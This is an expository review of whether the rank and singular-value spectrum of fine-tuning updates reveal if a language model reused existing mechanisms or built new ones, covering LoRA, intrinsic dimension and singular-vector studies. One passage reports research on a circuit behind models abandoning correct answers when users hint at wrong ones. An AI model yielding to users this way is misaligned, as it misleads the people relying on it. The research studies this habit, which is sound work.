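# Can the Rank and Spectrum of a Fine-Tuning Update Show Whether a Model Built Something New?

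## Weight updates, their spectra and the question they are asked to answer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in a few hundred large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Developers usually pretrain the model on a vast, general body of writing, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or write better code. The weight update, written ΔW, is a fine-tuned weight matrix minus its pretrained counterpart.

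Researchers study this update to learn what fine-tuning did to the model. Training may have strengthened machinery that the pretrained model already had for the new behaviour, or it may have built new machinery. ΔW would be a convenient way to tell which happened, because anyone with both sets of weights can compute it without running the model. Much writing about fine-tuning assumes that ΔW can be used this way, usually by looking at its rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the update changes a matrix.

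### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

For one pretrained matrix W with m rows and n columns, the update is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W.$$

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, has several such matrices in every layer. The attention part of a layer, which moves information between positions in the text, has query, key, value and output matrices, and the feed-forward part (the MLP) has two or three more. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured 168 separate updates for a model of only half a billion parameters. So "the rank of the update" nearly always means an average over many matrices, some of which may behave quite differently from the rest.

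Full fine-tuning trains every weight, and nothing in the procedure limits the rank of ΔW. It is also expensive. A fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes, and each new task needs another copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a way out. LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix and trains an added product of two thin matrices:

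$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Every input to BA has to pass through a bottleneck r numbers wide, so the product cannot have a rank above r, however long training lasts. Hu and colleagues fill A with random Gaussian numbers and B with zeros. The product is then zero at the start, and training begins exactly at the pretrained model.

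For an m × n matrix, full fine-tuning trains mn numbers, while LoRA with rank r trains r(m + n). With a 4096 × 4096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 16 × 8192 = 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or about 0.8% as many. On GPT-3, with r = 4 and adapters on only the query and value matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The other setting, α, is a constant that scales the adapter's contribution. Dividing it by r is meant to save the user from retuning everything when r changes. This scaling doesn't affect the cap on rank, since multiplying a matrix by a non-zero number never changes its rank, but it does affect which update training finds. If α stays fixed while r grows, the factor α/r shrinks and high-rank adapters learn less than they could. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends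 α = 2r. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared that choice with a fixed α of 8. The two settings did equally well on the target tasks, but the updates trained with α = 8 had a much smaller effective rank, one of the soft measures defined below.

A LoRA update has rank 16 because someone set r = 16, so the rank alone is not evidence about what the model learned. It can be informative to test whether the model still performs well when the rank is capped at a small value. If it does, a low-rank solution to the task exists, but full fine-tuning may still arrive at a different solution of much higher rank.

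### Directions and strengths

The standard tool for taking an update apart is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces,

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The v's are input directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and the u's are output directions with the same properties. Multiplying an input x by M takes the part of x along each v, scales it by the matching σ, and outputs the result along the matching u. The u's and v's are the singular vectors and the σ's are the singular values. The list of singular values, largest first, is the spectrum. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the decomposition to separate what a layer responds to, which is given by the singular vectors, from how much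 it responds, which is given by the singular values. Most of the arguments about reuse depend on that distinction.

The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, which researchers call its energy (the square root of this sum is the Frobenius norm). Researchers can therefore calculate the share of an update's energy that lies in its top direction, or in its top ten.

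Papers on "the spectrum of fine-tuning" variously decompose the pretrained matrix W, the update ΔW, or the fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW, and the choice matters a great deal. The singular values of ΔW give the strength of the update along each of its directions, but not whether W already used those directions heavily or barely at all. Determining that requires comparing singular vectors, as Yu and colleagues do between the pretrained and fine-tuned matrices. Shuttleworth and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to identify intruder dimensions, which are leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix that resemble no pretrained one.

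The rank measures below do not capture the size of an update. Doubling every entry of ΔW doubles every singular value but leaves these measures unchanged, so an update that barely changes the model can have the same rank as one that changes it drastically. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, therefore reports the relative weight change alongside its rank measure. The relative weight change is the Frobenius norm of ΔW divided by that of W.

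### Five meanings of "rank"

The algebraic rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. It is nearly useless for full fine-tuning. Thousands of small gradient steps change the weights at least slightly in every direction, so real updates have full rank, and a singular value of one millionth counts as much as one of ten. Researchers therefore use measures that account for the size of the singular values. To define them, let $p_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$ be the share of energy in direction i, and let $q_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$ be that direction's share of the sum of the singular values.

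The 90% energy rank, which Biderman and colleagues use, is the smallest number of top directions whose energy shares add up to at least 0.9. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the q's. It ranges from 1, when one direction has the entire share, to the total number of directions, when all the shares are equal. Roy and Vetterli proposed it for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007) as a real-valued extension of rank, because a quantity that changes only in whole steps is awkward to minimise. The participation ratio is one divided by the sum of the squared p's. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the top direction.

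Take two small spectra, one with a single dominant direction and one with four equal ones.

| Measure | Formula | Singular values (10, 1, 1, 1) | Singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic rank | number of $\sigma_i > 0$ | 4 | 4 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with $p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9$ | 1 | 4 |
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i)$ | about 2.2 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | about 1.06 | 4 |
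| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2 = 1/p_1$ | 1.03 | 4 |

In the lopsided case the total energy is 100 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 103, and the top direction holds 100 of it, or 97%. One direction is therefore enough to reach the 90% mark, and the stable rank is 103/100. The effective rank is about twice as high, at 2.2, because it uses the unsquared values, which give the three weak directions 3/13 of the total, or about 23%, compared with less than 3% of the energy. Using the squared shares in the same entropy formula lowers the result to about 1.2. When the four values are equal, all five measures agree.

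Real updates look more like the lopsided case, but with a far longer tail. Altaf fine-tuned every weight of a small Qwen model on 10,000 instruction examples and expressed each measure as a fraction of the maximum possible rank, averaged over the matrices. Effective rank was 82% of the maximum, the 90% energy rank 54%, the participation ratio 38% and stable rank just under 10%. A cruder measure, which counts singular values at least one hundredth as large as the top one, gave 97%. Researchers could therefore accurately describe this update as nearly full-rank or as concentrated in its top directions, depending on the measure, so they need to name the measure when they call an update "high rank".

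The disagreement has a tidy mathematical source. Altaf points out that three of the five measures belong to one family, the exponentials of the Rényi entropies,

$$R_\beta = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\beta}\Big)^{1/(1-\beta)}.$$

At β = 0, $R_\beta$ counts the non-zero directions. At β = 2 it is the participation ratio, and as β goes to infinity it becomes the stable rank. Raising β gives the strongest directions more weight. For any matrix, $R_\beta$ falls or stays level as β rises, so a stable rank below the participation ratio is not a distinctive feature of a particular update. Effective rank and the 90% energy rank do not belong to the $R_\beta$ family, though for Altaf's updates their values fall between the count of non-zero directions and the participation ratio.

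The terminology is confusing. Rudelson and Vershynin's *Sampling from large matrices* gives the formula for stable rank under the name "numerical rank", a term others use for the number of singular values above a small tolerance. For a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first definition gives 1.03 and the second gives 4. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) use "intrinsic dimension" for the smallest number of trainable parameters, spread through the whole model by a fixed random map, that reaches a set share of full fine-tuning performance. This is not the rank of any matrix, but Hu and colleagues borrowed the adjective for their hypothesis that updates have a low "intrinsic rank".

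### What would count as building something

In this literature, a mechanism is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers call a mechanism a circuit once they have traced it component by component. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a typical definition of a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that runs from the inputs towards the output and suffices to produce a target behaviour. The components are often attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. Each head picks out certain earlier positions in the text and copies information from them.

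Fine-tuning counts as construction if it produces a mechanism that the pretrained model lacked. It counts as reuse if it strengthens, weakens or redirects mechanisms that the pretrained model already had. The border is not perfectly sharp, because training can combine old parts in new ways. For example, it might link two existing heads that never interacted before, so that together they do something neither could do alone. These definitions count that as construction because the joint computation is new.

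Both definitions are about what components do, so the direct way to test them is to interfere with components. A researcher first looks for a part of the fine-tuned model whose removal (called ablation) breaks the new ability, then checks whether that part had the same function before fine-tuning. This is evidence of reuse if it did, and of construction if it did not.

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user adds a hint towards a wrong one, and Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran a test of this kind on that habit in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They reset the outputs of eight attention heads to what the same heads produced on the same question without the hint. In three models this reversed between 69% and 92% of the held-out switches, pooled over four kinds of hint, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. They then copied the pretrained model's query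 and output weights for such heads into the fine-tuned model. Its tendency to follow hints barely changed, so fine-tuning had not put the habit into those weights. This is good evidence for reuse, but Gupta and colleagues note that a transplanted head still takes its inputs from the fine-tuned model's other layers, so any effect of fine-tuning on the habit could lie there.

The same experiments show how easily a comparison can make fine-tuning appear to have built something new. Four of the six pretrained models could barely answer questions correctly in chat format, the layout of user and assistant turns in which people use the finished models. A model with few right answers has few to abandon, so in that format fine-tuning seemed to add the habit in four models. When Gupta and colleagues gave the questions to both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions as plain text, the increase vanished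 or reversed in three of those four. The machinery already existed in those three before fine-tuning, but the chat-format test had not activated it.

Evidence from ablation also needs a control, because removing a large enough piece of any network will hurt its performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) removed the circuit for a multiple-choice task from a one-billion-parameter model late in its pretraining. When the circuit was drawn from the top 30% of components, accuracy fell from between 93% and 98% to about 29%. Removing random components of matched capacity lowered it to between 38% and 63%, so the circuit mattered more than random components, but by less than the raw drop suggests. When the circuit was drawn from the top 10%, removing random components did just as much damage.

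One kind of evidence for construction is an attention head that is active in a circuit after training but not before. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) lists such "emergent" heads by comparing circuits before and after the training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. Ablation is then meant to confirm that the new heads carry the new skill. In a distilled Qwen model with seven billion parameters, ablating the reasoning heads lowered one of four benchmark scores, from 81.9 to 78.3, and raised the other three. A head can evidently be new to a circuit without the model depending on it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) scores how necessary and how sufficient each head is before and after training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, a cluster of heads scored higher on both measures than in the pretrained model. This suggests construction,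 but those heads may already have performed the same function more weakly, and importance scores alone cannot exclude this.

Subtraction cannot replace such tests. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) starts from an idealised picture in which fine-tuning leaves the old circuits alone and adds new ones, so that each layer's output is the sum of the old and new circuits' contributions. It then defines a layer's fine-tuning component as the fine-tuned layer's output minus the pretrained layer's output on the same input. This split is exact for any fine-tuned model, so it cannot show that new circuits exist. If fine-tuning had only doubled the strength of an old circuit, both the fine-tuning component and ΔW would still be non-zero.

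### Three readings of an update

There are broadly three readings of what an update's spectrum shows about mechanism. The reuse reading is that an update that is small, needs few directions, or leaves the pretrained singular vectors in place shows that fine-tuning re-weighted mechanisms the model already had. The construction reading is that a high-rank update, or a fine-tuned matrix with prominent new singular vectors, shows that fine-tuning built something new. The sceptical reading is that rank alone can't distinguish the two, because updates of the same rank can either re-weight existing mechanisms or build new ones.

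Each of the first two involves a step from the geometry of single matrices to a computation that usually runs across several layers. Readers often take that step themselves, and the papers they cite for it tend to claim less. The first two are intuitive because it seems that strengthening an existing computation should take only a small change along existing directions, and that a new computation should need new ones.

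Aghajanyan and colleagues argue that pretraining compresses tasks, so that a short description is enough to specify a new one. Their claim is about description length, not circuits. Hu and colleagues suggest that a LoRA update "potentially" amplifies features that pretraining learned but did not emphasise, though their conclusion calls the mechanism behind fine-tuning "far from clear". In a footnote, they add that they do not expect a small r to work for every task, for instance when the new task is in a different language from the pretraining text.

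The researchers cited for the construction reading are equally cautious. Biderman and colleagues found high-rank updates when they continued a model's pretraining on code, but they note that this does not rule out low-rank solutions, and that rebuilding a weight matrix may take a higher rank than the task requires. Shuttleworth and colleagues link intruder dimensions to forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, but found no significant relation between the number of intruder dimensions and accuracy on the new task. They also report that effective rank is not enough to explain the behavioural differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

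Two recent papers go further. Yu and colleagues write that fine-tuning works within an inherited spectral structure "rather than constructing task-specific directions from scratch", which is a strong claim, but about directions rather than circuits. Turkoglu and colleagues name the choice between reuse and relearning in their title and study it through the weights. Even they interpret their spectral measures together with task performance, because a model whose leading singular vectors have not changed may have reused what it knew or may not have adapted enough.

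## The case for reuse from low intrinsic dimension

Suppose someone freezes the 355 million weights of a pretrained language model, trains only 207 numbers, and finds that the model learns to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. At 32 bits each, those numbers take up 828 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That seems far too little to hold a mechanism for comparing the meanings of sentences, including the vocabulary and grammar it needs. Nearly everything the adapted model uses must have been in the frozen weights already, so training probably just steered the model towards something it could almost do.

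Aghajanyan and colleagues ran this experiment in 2020, and it is the best-known evidence for reuse. People have concluded from it that fine-tuning updates have low rank and that fine-tuning builds nothing new. These two conclusions need separate checks.

### Training along random directions

The method comes from *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor et al., 2018). The paper begins with a toy problem with 1,000 parameters, where the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave a flat, 990-dimensional set of solutions. The intrinsic dimension is the difference, 1,000 − 990 = 10, which is the number of conditions training has to satisfy.

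Nobody can write down the solution set of a real network, so Li and colleagues probe it by experiment. They string all D weights into one long vector θ and write

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\theta_d.$$

Here θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a D × d matrix whose columns are random directions of length one, and θ_d is a list of d trainable numbers. θ₀ and P stay fixed. Since θ_d starts at zero, training starts exactly at θ₀. Each step can change all D weights, but only along the d directions in P. The researcher trains with a small d, then repeats the training with larger values. The smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training is called d₉₀.

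In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost always cross a given infinite wall, because the line's one dimension and the wall's two add up to three, but it will almost always miss a given wire. Similarly, a random d-dimensional plane can be expected to meet a flat solution set once d plus the set's dimension reaches the dimension of the whole space. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the solution set with probability one.

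Li and colleagues found low values for many problems. A classifier of handwritten digits with 199,210 weights had a d₉₀ of about 750, and a smaller convolutional network had one of 290. Balancing a simulated pendulum had a d₉₀ of 4. But when they assigned the digit labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them, d₉₀ rose to 190,000.

### Applying the method to pretrained models

Aghajanyan and colleagues changed the starting point θ₀ to a pretrained model, so d₉₀ becomes the number of parameters needed to adapt it. A dense P was impractical because for RoBERTa-Large (a 2019 text model) and d = 1000 it would fill 1.42 terabytes. They used the Fastfood transform, which imitates a dense random matrix without storing one. They also put the newly added classification layer under the same d parameters, so it couldn't be trained separately.

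The paper measures two versions of the dimension. The plain version ignores the model's layers. The structure-aware version uses one parameter per layer as a trainable scale, which lets training concentrate the update in the layers that matter most. The table gives d₉₀ for two tasks: MRPC, which is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases (about 3,700 training examples), and QQP, which is to decide whether two questions are equivalent (about 363,000).

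| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, structure-aware | QQP, plain | QQP, structure-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The larger models usually need fewer parameters, although BERT-Large is an exception on MRPC under the plain measure. A wider survey of published models on MRPC showed the same trend, but it was not a controlled experiment because the models also differed in training data and method. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that training a matched series was too expensive.

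In their experiment most relevant to reuse, they trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured d₉₀ on six tasks every 10,000 steps. This value fell steadily, even though pretraining never used the data for those tasks, and it was higher for harder tasks throughout. So pretraining does supply something that lets the model adapt later with fewer trainable parameters. The data are incomplete near the start, however, because some early checkpoints could not beat always guessing the most common answer, even with full fine-tuning.

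Aghajanyan and colleagues also derive a bound on how well such a model generalises. With high probability,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + O\!\left(\sqrt{d/m}\right),$$

where m is the number of training examples. Leaving aside the unstated constant, d = 207 and m = 3,700 give a gap of about 0.24. Putting all 355 million weights in place of d gives about 310, which is useless as a bound on an error that cannot exceed 1. This helps to explain why a huge model can learn from a few thousand examples without merely memorising them.

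But the bound covers only models trained inside the random subspace, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that ordinary training stays in such a subspace. The bound also doesn't show where a mechanism came from. Araya and colleagues prove a similar bound without relying on pretraining, so a mechanism built from scratch with 207 parameters would have much the same guarantee.

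### From few parameters to low rank

Hu and colleagues cite both of these studies as the inspiration for LoRA and for their hypothesis of a low "intrinsic rank".

They tested this on GPT-3. With adapters on the query and value matrices, rank 1 scored 73.4% on WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, and rank 64 scored 73.5%. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 91.3% and 91.4%. Rank 1 did less well when they adapted only the query matrices, scoring 68.8% on WikiSQL against 70.5% for rank 4.

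Hu and colleagues next compared the directions that different adapters learned. The top direction of a rank-8 adapter overlapped substantially with that of a rank-64 adapter, but most of their other directions did not. They suggest that these other directions may be mostly noise picked up in training.

They also compared one rank-4 update with W, the pretrained query matrix it modified. The update had a Frobenius norm of 6.91. Restricted to the update's input and output directions, W had a norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for W's own top four directions. They based their suggestion that LoRA amplifies neglected features on the ratio 6.91/0.32, or about 21.5.

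This is weaker evidence for reuse than it may seem. Although 0.32 is well above chance, it is tiny next to W's total norm of 61.95. The same numbers could also support construction, with fine-tuning writing strongly into directions that W barely used. A ratio of norms also doesn't show that the update strengthens W's existing pairings of inputs and outputs, because an update that sent the same inputs to different outputs within that small space would give the same ratio.

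The larger problem is the step from dimension to rank, because an update with few degrees of freedom can still have high rank. For example, a 4096 × 4096 update could be tR, where R is a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers and t is the only trainable parameter. This update has one degree of freedom, but for any non-zero t its rank is 4096 with probability one. Its stable rank, a softer measure, is also high, at about 1,024.

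Each rank-one update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix is a product $uv^{\top}$ of two vectors with 4096 entries each. Multiplying $u$ by a nonzero number and dividing $v$ by the same number leaves the product unchanged, so the set of these updates has 4096 + 4096 − 1 = 8,191 degrees of freedom. In general, the set of m × n matrices of rank r has r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom.

Aghajanyan and colleagues used a random map that spreads each parameter densely across the whole model, so their 207-parameter update to RoBERTa-Large almost certainly had a high rank in every large matrix it touched. Its success showed that high-rank updates with very few free parameters can work. LoRA's success with small r is separate evidence that low-rank updates can also work, at least on the tasks Hu and colleagues tried, but full fine-tuning doesn't necessarily find them. Hu and colleagues' analysis of directions covered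 only LoRA updates, so it can't settle whether full fine-tuning does.

Later terminology has made intrinsic dimension and rank harder to distinguish. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper on models that control robots, defines the "LoRA-based intrinsic dimension" of a task as the smallest LoRA rank that comes close enough to a target loss. This quantity is usable, but it is a rank, so the low intrinsic dimensions reported in 2018 and 2020 are not evidence that it is small.

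### What the 90% mark leaves out

Li and colleagues chose a 90% threshold for practical reasons. When they required performance indistinguishable from that of a well-tuned network, the measured dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as high as D, because tiny differences in accuracy near the top of the curve greatly change where it crosses the threshold. That is a good reason to avoid a 100% threshold when comparing the difficulty of problems, but not to assume that the model achieves the last tenth of performance in the same way as the rest. If existing features handle nine cases in ten and the tenth requires a new computation, d₉₀ could miss it.

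The 90% threshold is also easier to reach than it looks, because it is measured from zero accuracy rather than from the accuracy of guessing. Hu and colleagues list 90.9% accuracy for a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, and 90% of that is about 82%. Roughly two-thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 67%. On those figures, 207 parameters need to recover only about 15 of the 24 points between that baseline and full fine-tuning.

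MRPC and QQP are also easy tasks. They have only two labels, and a model pretrained on large amounts of text has probably learned a good deal about similarity of meaning, so we would expect fine-tuning to reuse that knowledge. A low intrinsic dimension on paraphrase detection is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model is taught a new programming language, and LoRA has done less well in some later work on code and mathematics.

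### Whether a few numbers can select a new computation

Even a tiny update does not rule out that the model built something new. Li and colleagues' networks started from random weights, so the pendulum network had no balancing mechanism to reuse, and it acquired one by adjusting 4 numbers. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that, with only 10 trainable dimensions, randomly initialised networks for solving differential equations reached the same loss as full training.

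Araya and colleagues study this theoretically, using a "student" network with one hidden layer of M neurons that has to reproduce a "teacher" with R neurons, where both take D inputs. They show that, with unlimited data, the student's intrinsic dimension lies between R(D − 2) + M and R(D + 1) + M. For D = 100, R = 5 and M = 1,000, that is between 1,490 and 1,505, out of 102,000 parameters. The student had no earlier training. Its intrinsic dimension is low because the target is simple and the student has plenty of spare capacity.

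A low intrinsic dimension therefore indicates how plentiful the solutions are. Pretraining could make them plentiful by building the whole mechanism in advance, or by building parts that many small changes could join together. The counting argument at the start of this section makes it very unlikely that fine-tuning wrote an elaborate mechanism from scratch, but it does not rule out a new combination of old parts, which counts as construction under the definitions used here. For example, a unit that switches on when the sum of two binary (0 or 1) inputs exceeds a threshold computes OR at a threshold of 0.5 and AND at 1.5, so changing one number gives the network a computation it did not perform before.

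The relevant comparison for reuse is therefore between the number of parameters a task needs with pretraining and the number it needs without. Aghajanyan and colleagues' falling intrinsic-dimension curves come closest to that comparison, and they are better evidence than the figure of 207 on its own.

The most extreme recent result is more persuasive evidence of reuse, mainly for a different reason. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their method takes the leading singular vectors of each pretrained matrix and trains a few shared numbers that recombine them. With reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct final answers, training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked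 solutions reached only 83% with the same number of parameters.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model must absorb under each method. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, while a model imitating a worked solution has to learn its wording as well as its logic. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, similarly links the success of very low-rank LoRA in reinforcement learning to how little capacity the training needs.

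Here the case for reuse rests more on what the model could do beforehand than on how few parameters were trained (13). It already solved three-quarters of the problems. In a second set of runs, for which Morris and colleagues took the baseline from earlier work, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 91.8% after 13 parameters were trained, so some of the 15-point gain in the first set may reflect how the test was run. The gains on harder problems are more interesting. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, rose from 3.3% to 16.0%. Morris and colleagues add that Qwen may have seen problems similar to those in GSM8K during pretraining, and that Llama models needed more parameters for the same task.

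### How dimension varies with task and layer

The figures for BERT and RoBERTa are dated. Both models are tiny by current standards, and recent research has shifted from whether the intrinsic dimension is low to what changes it.

A task's intrinsic dimension depends heavily on how its solutions are written. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the model (Gemma-3 4B) and the GSM8K problems fixed and varied only the style of the solutions in the training data. They counted LoRA parameters instead of random directions, so their figures are not comparable with d₉₀ from the older studies. Reaching the same training accuracy took 1.49 million parameters with solutions written as short programs, 3.92 million with brief explanations, and 5,246 million with bare answers. The last figure is larger than the model's own parameter count,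 which is possible because a full-rank adapter has more parameters than the matrix it modifies.

Reuse can explain part of this, because written steps let the model apply arithmetic it already knows one piece at a time, whereas a bare answer requires the whole calculation at once. But when Prasad and colleagues inserted two irrelevant steps into each brief explanation, the required dimension rose from 3.92 million to 533 million. Irrelevant steps are hard to predict from the problem, so the model probably had to memorise them. The model trained on bare answers scored only 15% on the test problems, which also suggests memorisation. A high dimension is therefore no better evidence of construction than a low one is of reuse.

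*Gradient Intrinsic Dimensionality Alignment* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual layers. It defines "gradient intrinsic dimensionality" as the effective rank of a layer's gradient, the matrix of weight changes computed at a given training step, during full fine-tuning. This measure is largely unrelated to Li and colleagues' quantity. It varies from layer to layer and can be more than 100 times the LoRA rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports less extreme figures for the same work, up to 300 against a typical LoRA rank of 8.

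This is compatible with the 207-parameter result. A gradient can be spread across hundreds of directions within each matrix even if training along 207 random directions through the whole model is enough to reach 90% of full performance. Some of the gradient's spread may also be noise from the particular examples in a batch.

Ye and colleagues' remedy shows that, in practice, rank can increase while the parameter count stays the same. They replace a single adapter with several smaller ones arranged along the diagonal of the matrix. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 parameters. Eight rank-8 adapters on 512 × 512 diagonal blocks have the same total, but their combined rank can reach 64. They fit the number of blocks to each layer's gradient and report better results than standard LoRA on language, mathematics, code and image tasks, without adding parameters.

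It is less clear how far to trust the differences between layers. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) argues that effective rank alone is a poor guide to where an adapter needs capacity, and combines it with a measure of how sensitive the loss is to each layer. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) finds that under reinforcement learning the gradient is too evenly spread across layers for reallocating rank to help. The study had no supervised run on the same model and data, so it does not show how much of that evenness comes from reinforcement learning.

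## The case for reuse from preserved singular vectors

Another argument for reuse is based on comparing directions rather than counting parameters. If a fine-tuned layer has the same leading singular vectors as the pretrained one, it presumably still picks out the same features, and fine-tuning has only changed how much weight each feature gets.

This argument combines the claim that fine-tuning leaves the leading singular vectors in place with the claim that the model learns through changes to the singular values. Good evidence supports the first claim in some kinds of model. The second describes full fine-tuning poorly, although training the singular values alone works surprisingly often.

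### Comparing and swapping vectors

Yu and colleagues order the singular vectors of each matrix by singular value, before and after fine-tuning, and compare the vectors in the same position. For the output vectors, they compute the absolute cosine $|\tilde u_i^{\top} u_i|$, where $u_i$ is the i-th pretrained vector and $\tilde u_i$ is the i-th fine-tuned one. They do the same for the input vectors $v_i$. A value of 1 means that the direction has not changed, and 0 means that the two vectors are perpendicular. They ignore the sign because flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged.

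In about thirty published image and language models, the leading singular vectors stayed well aligned. Similarity fell in deeper layers and further down the ranking. The language models are mostly BERT and its relatives, which are far smaller than today's chatbots. The main analysis covers the top 30 vectors, which hold only 10–15% of a matrix's energy in the image models where Yu and colleagues measured this. These vectors matter more than that share suggests, since removing vectors from the top of the ranking hurt performance immediately, while removing 90% of all vectors, starting from the bottom, made almost no difference on some tasks.

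Yu and colleagues then took BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI and on QNLI (where the model judges whether a passage answers a question) and put the pretrained singular vectors back, keeping the fine-tuned singular values. Performance barely changed. Exchanging the top 30 vectors between models fine-tuned for different tasks also did little harm, but replacing them with random vectors or zeros hurt performance a lot.

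So BERT depends on its leading directions, and fine-tuning for one task leaves them usable for another. The swaps are weaker evidence about where the new ability comes from. If a vector has hardly moved, replacing it with its old version hardly changes the matrix, so we should expect little damage. Swapping in random vectors changes the matrix far more and, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, also destroys the orthogonality of the singular vectors. A fairer control would use random vectors as close to the fine-tuned ones as the pretrained ones are. The task-specific changes could also lie in the lower-ranked vectors, which swapping the top 30 doesn't affect.

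Their last test restricts training to the old directions. They write the fine-tuned matrix as

$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}} = U(\Sigma + A)V^{\top},$$

where U, Σ and V come from the pretrained matrix, and A is zero except for a trainable k × k block in its top left corner. With k = 300 in four matrices of the language model DeBERTa-v3-base, this gives 4 × 300² = 360,000 trainable numbers. The model averaged 86.73 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI and QNLI, compared with 88.25 for full fine-tuning.

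Only the 300 diagonal entries of each block change the strength of an existing pairing. The other 89,700 connect an input direction to a different output direction, so the method can also create new pairings. In a comparison on MNLI, blocks from the middle or bottom of the ranking did nearly as well as the leading one, which weakens the idea that the new task needs the leading directions. A few hundred directions of almost any kind may be enough, as the success of random subspaces in the previous section suggests.

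### Why small updates preserve large directions

Yu and colleagues give their own explanation for the stability, and it is fairly deflating. They compare the strength of the update with that of the pretrained matrix at each rank,

$$r_i = \frac{\sigma_i(\Delta W)}{\sigma_i(W)},$$

and find that the smaller this ratio, the better the pretrained vector survives. They call the size of the update the "primary driver" of stability. In a few cases the update was about as strong as the pretrained matrix and the leading vector still survived, because the update pointed the same way. This alignment fades quickly with rank, and at rank 100 it was below 0.1 everywhere.

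How far a small update turns the singular vectors depends on its size relative to the gap between neighbouring singular values. If a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix has singular values 10 and 5, adding 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries turns its singular vectors by about 0.6 degrees. If the singular values are 10 and 9.9, the same update turns them by 22.5 degrees. In trained networks, the largest singular values are usually far apart and the smaller ones close together, so almost any small update, including random noise, will barely change the leading vectors but substantially change the lower ones.

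Yu and colleagues argue that the stability of the singular vectors nevertheless reflects the task. They fine-tuned a small image model twice on the same pictures, once with true labels and once with shuffled ones, and the vectors moved much further with shuffled labels. But a model can only memorise shuffled labels, which probably takes larger weight changes. They do not report comparing the two runs at equal update size. They also found no reliable relation between the similarity of the vectors and performance on the new task.

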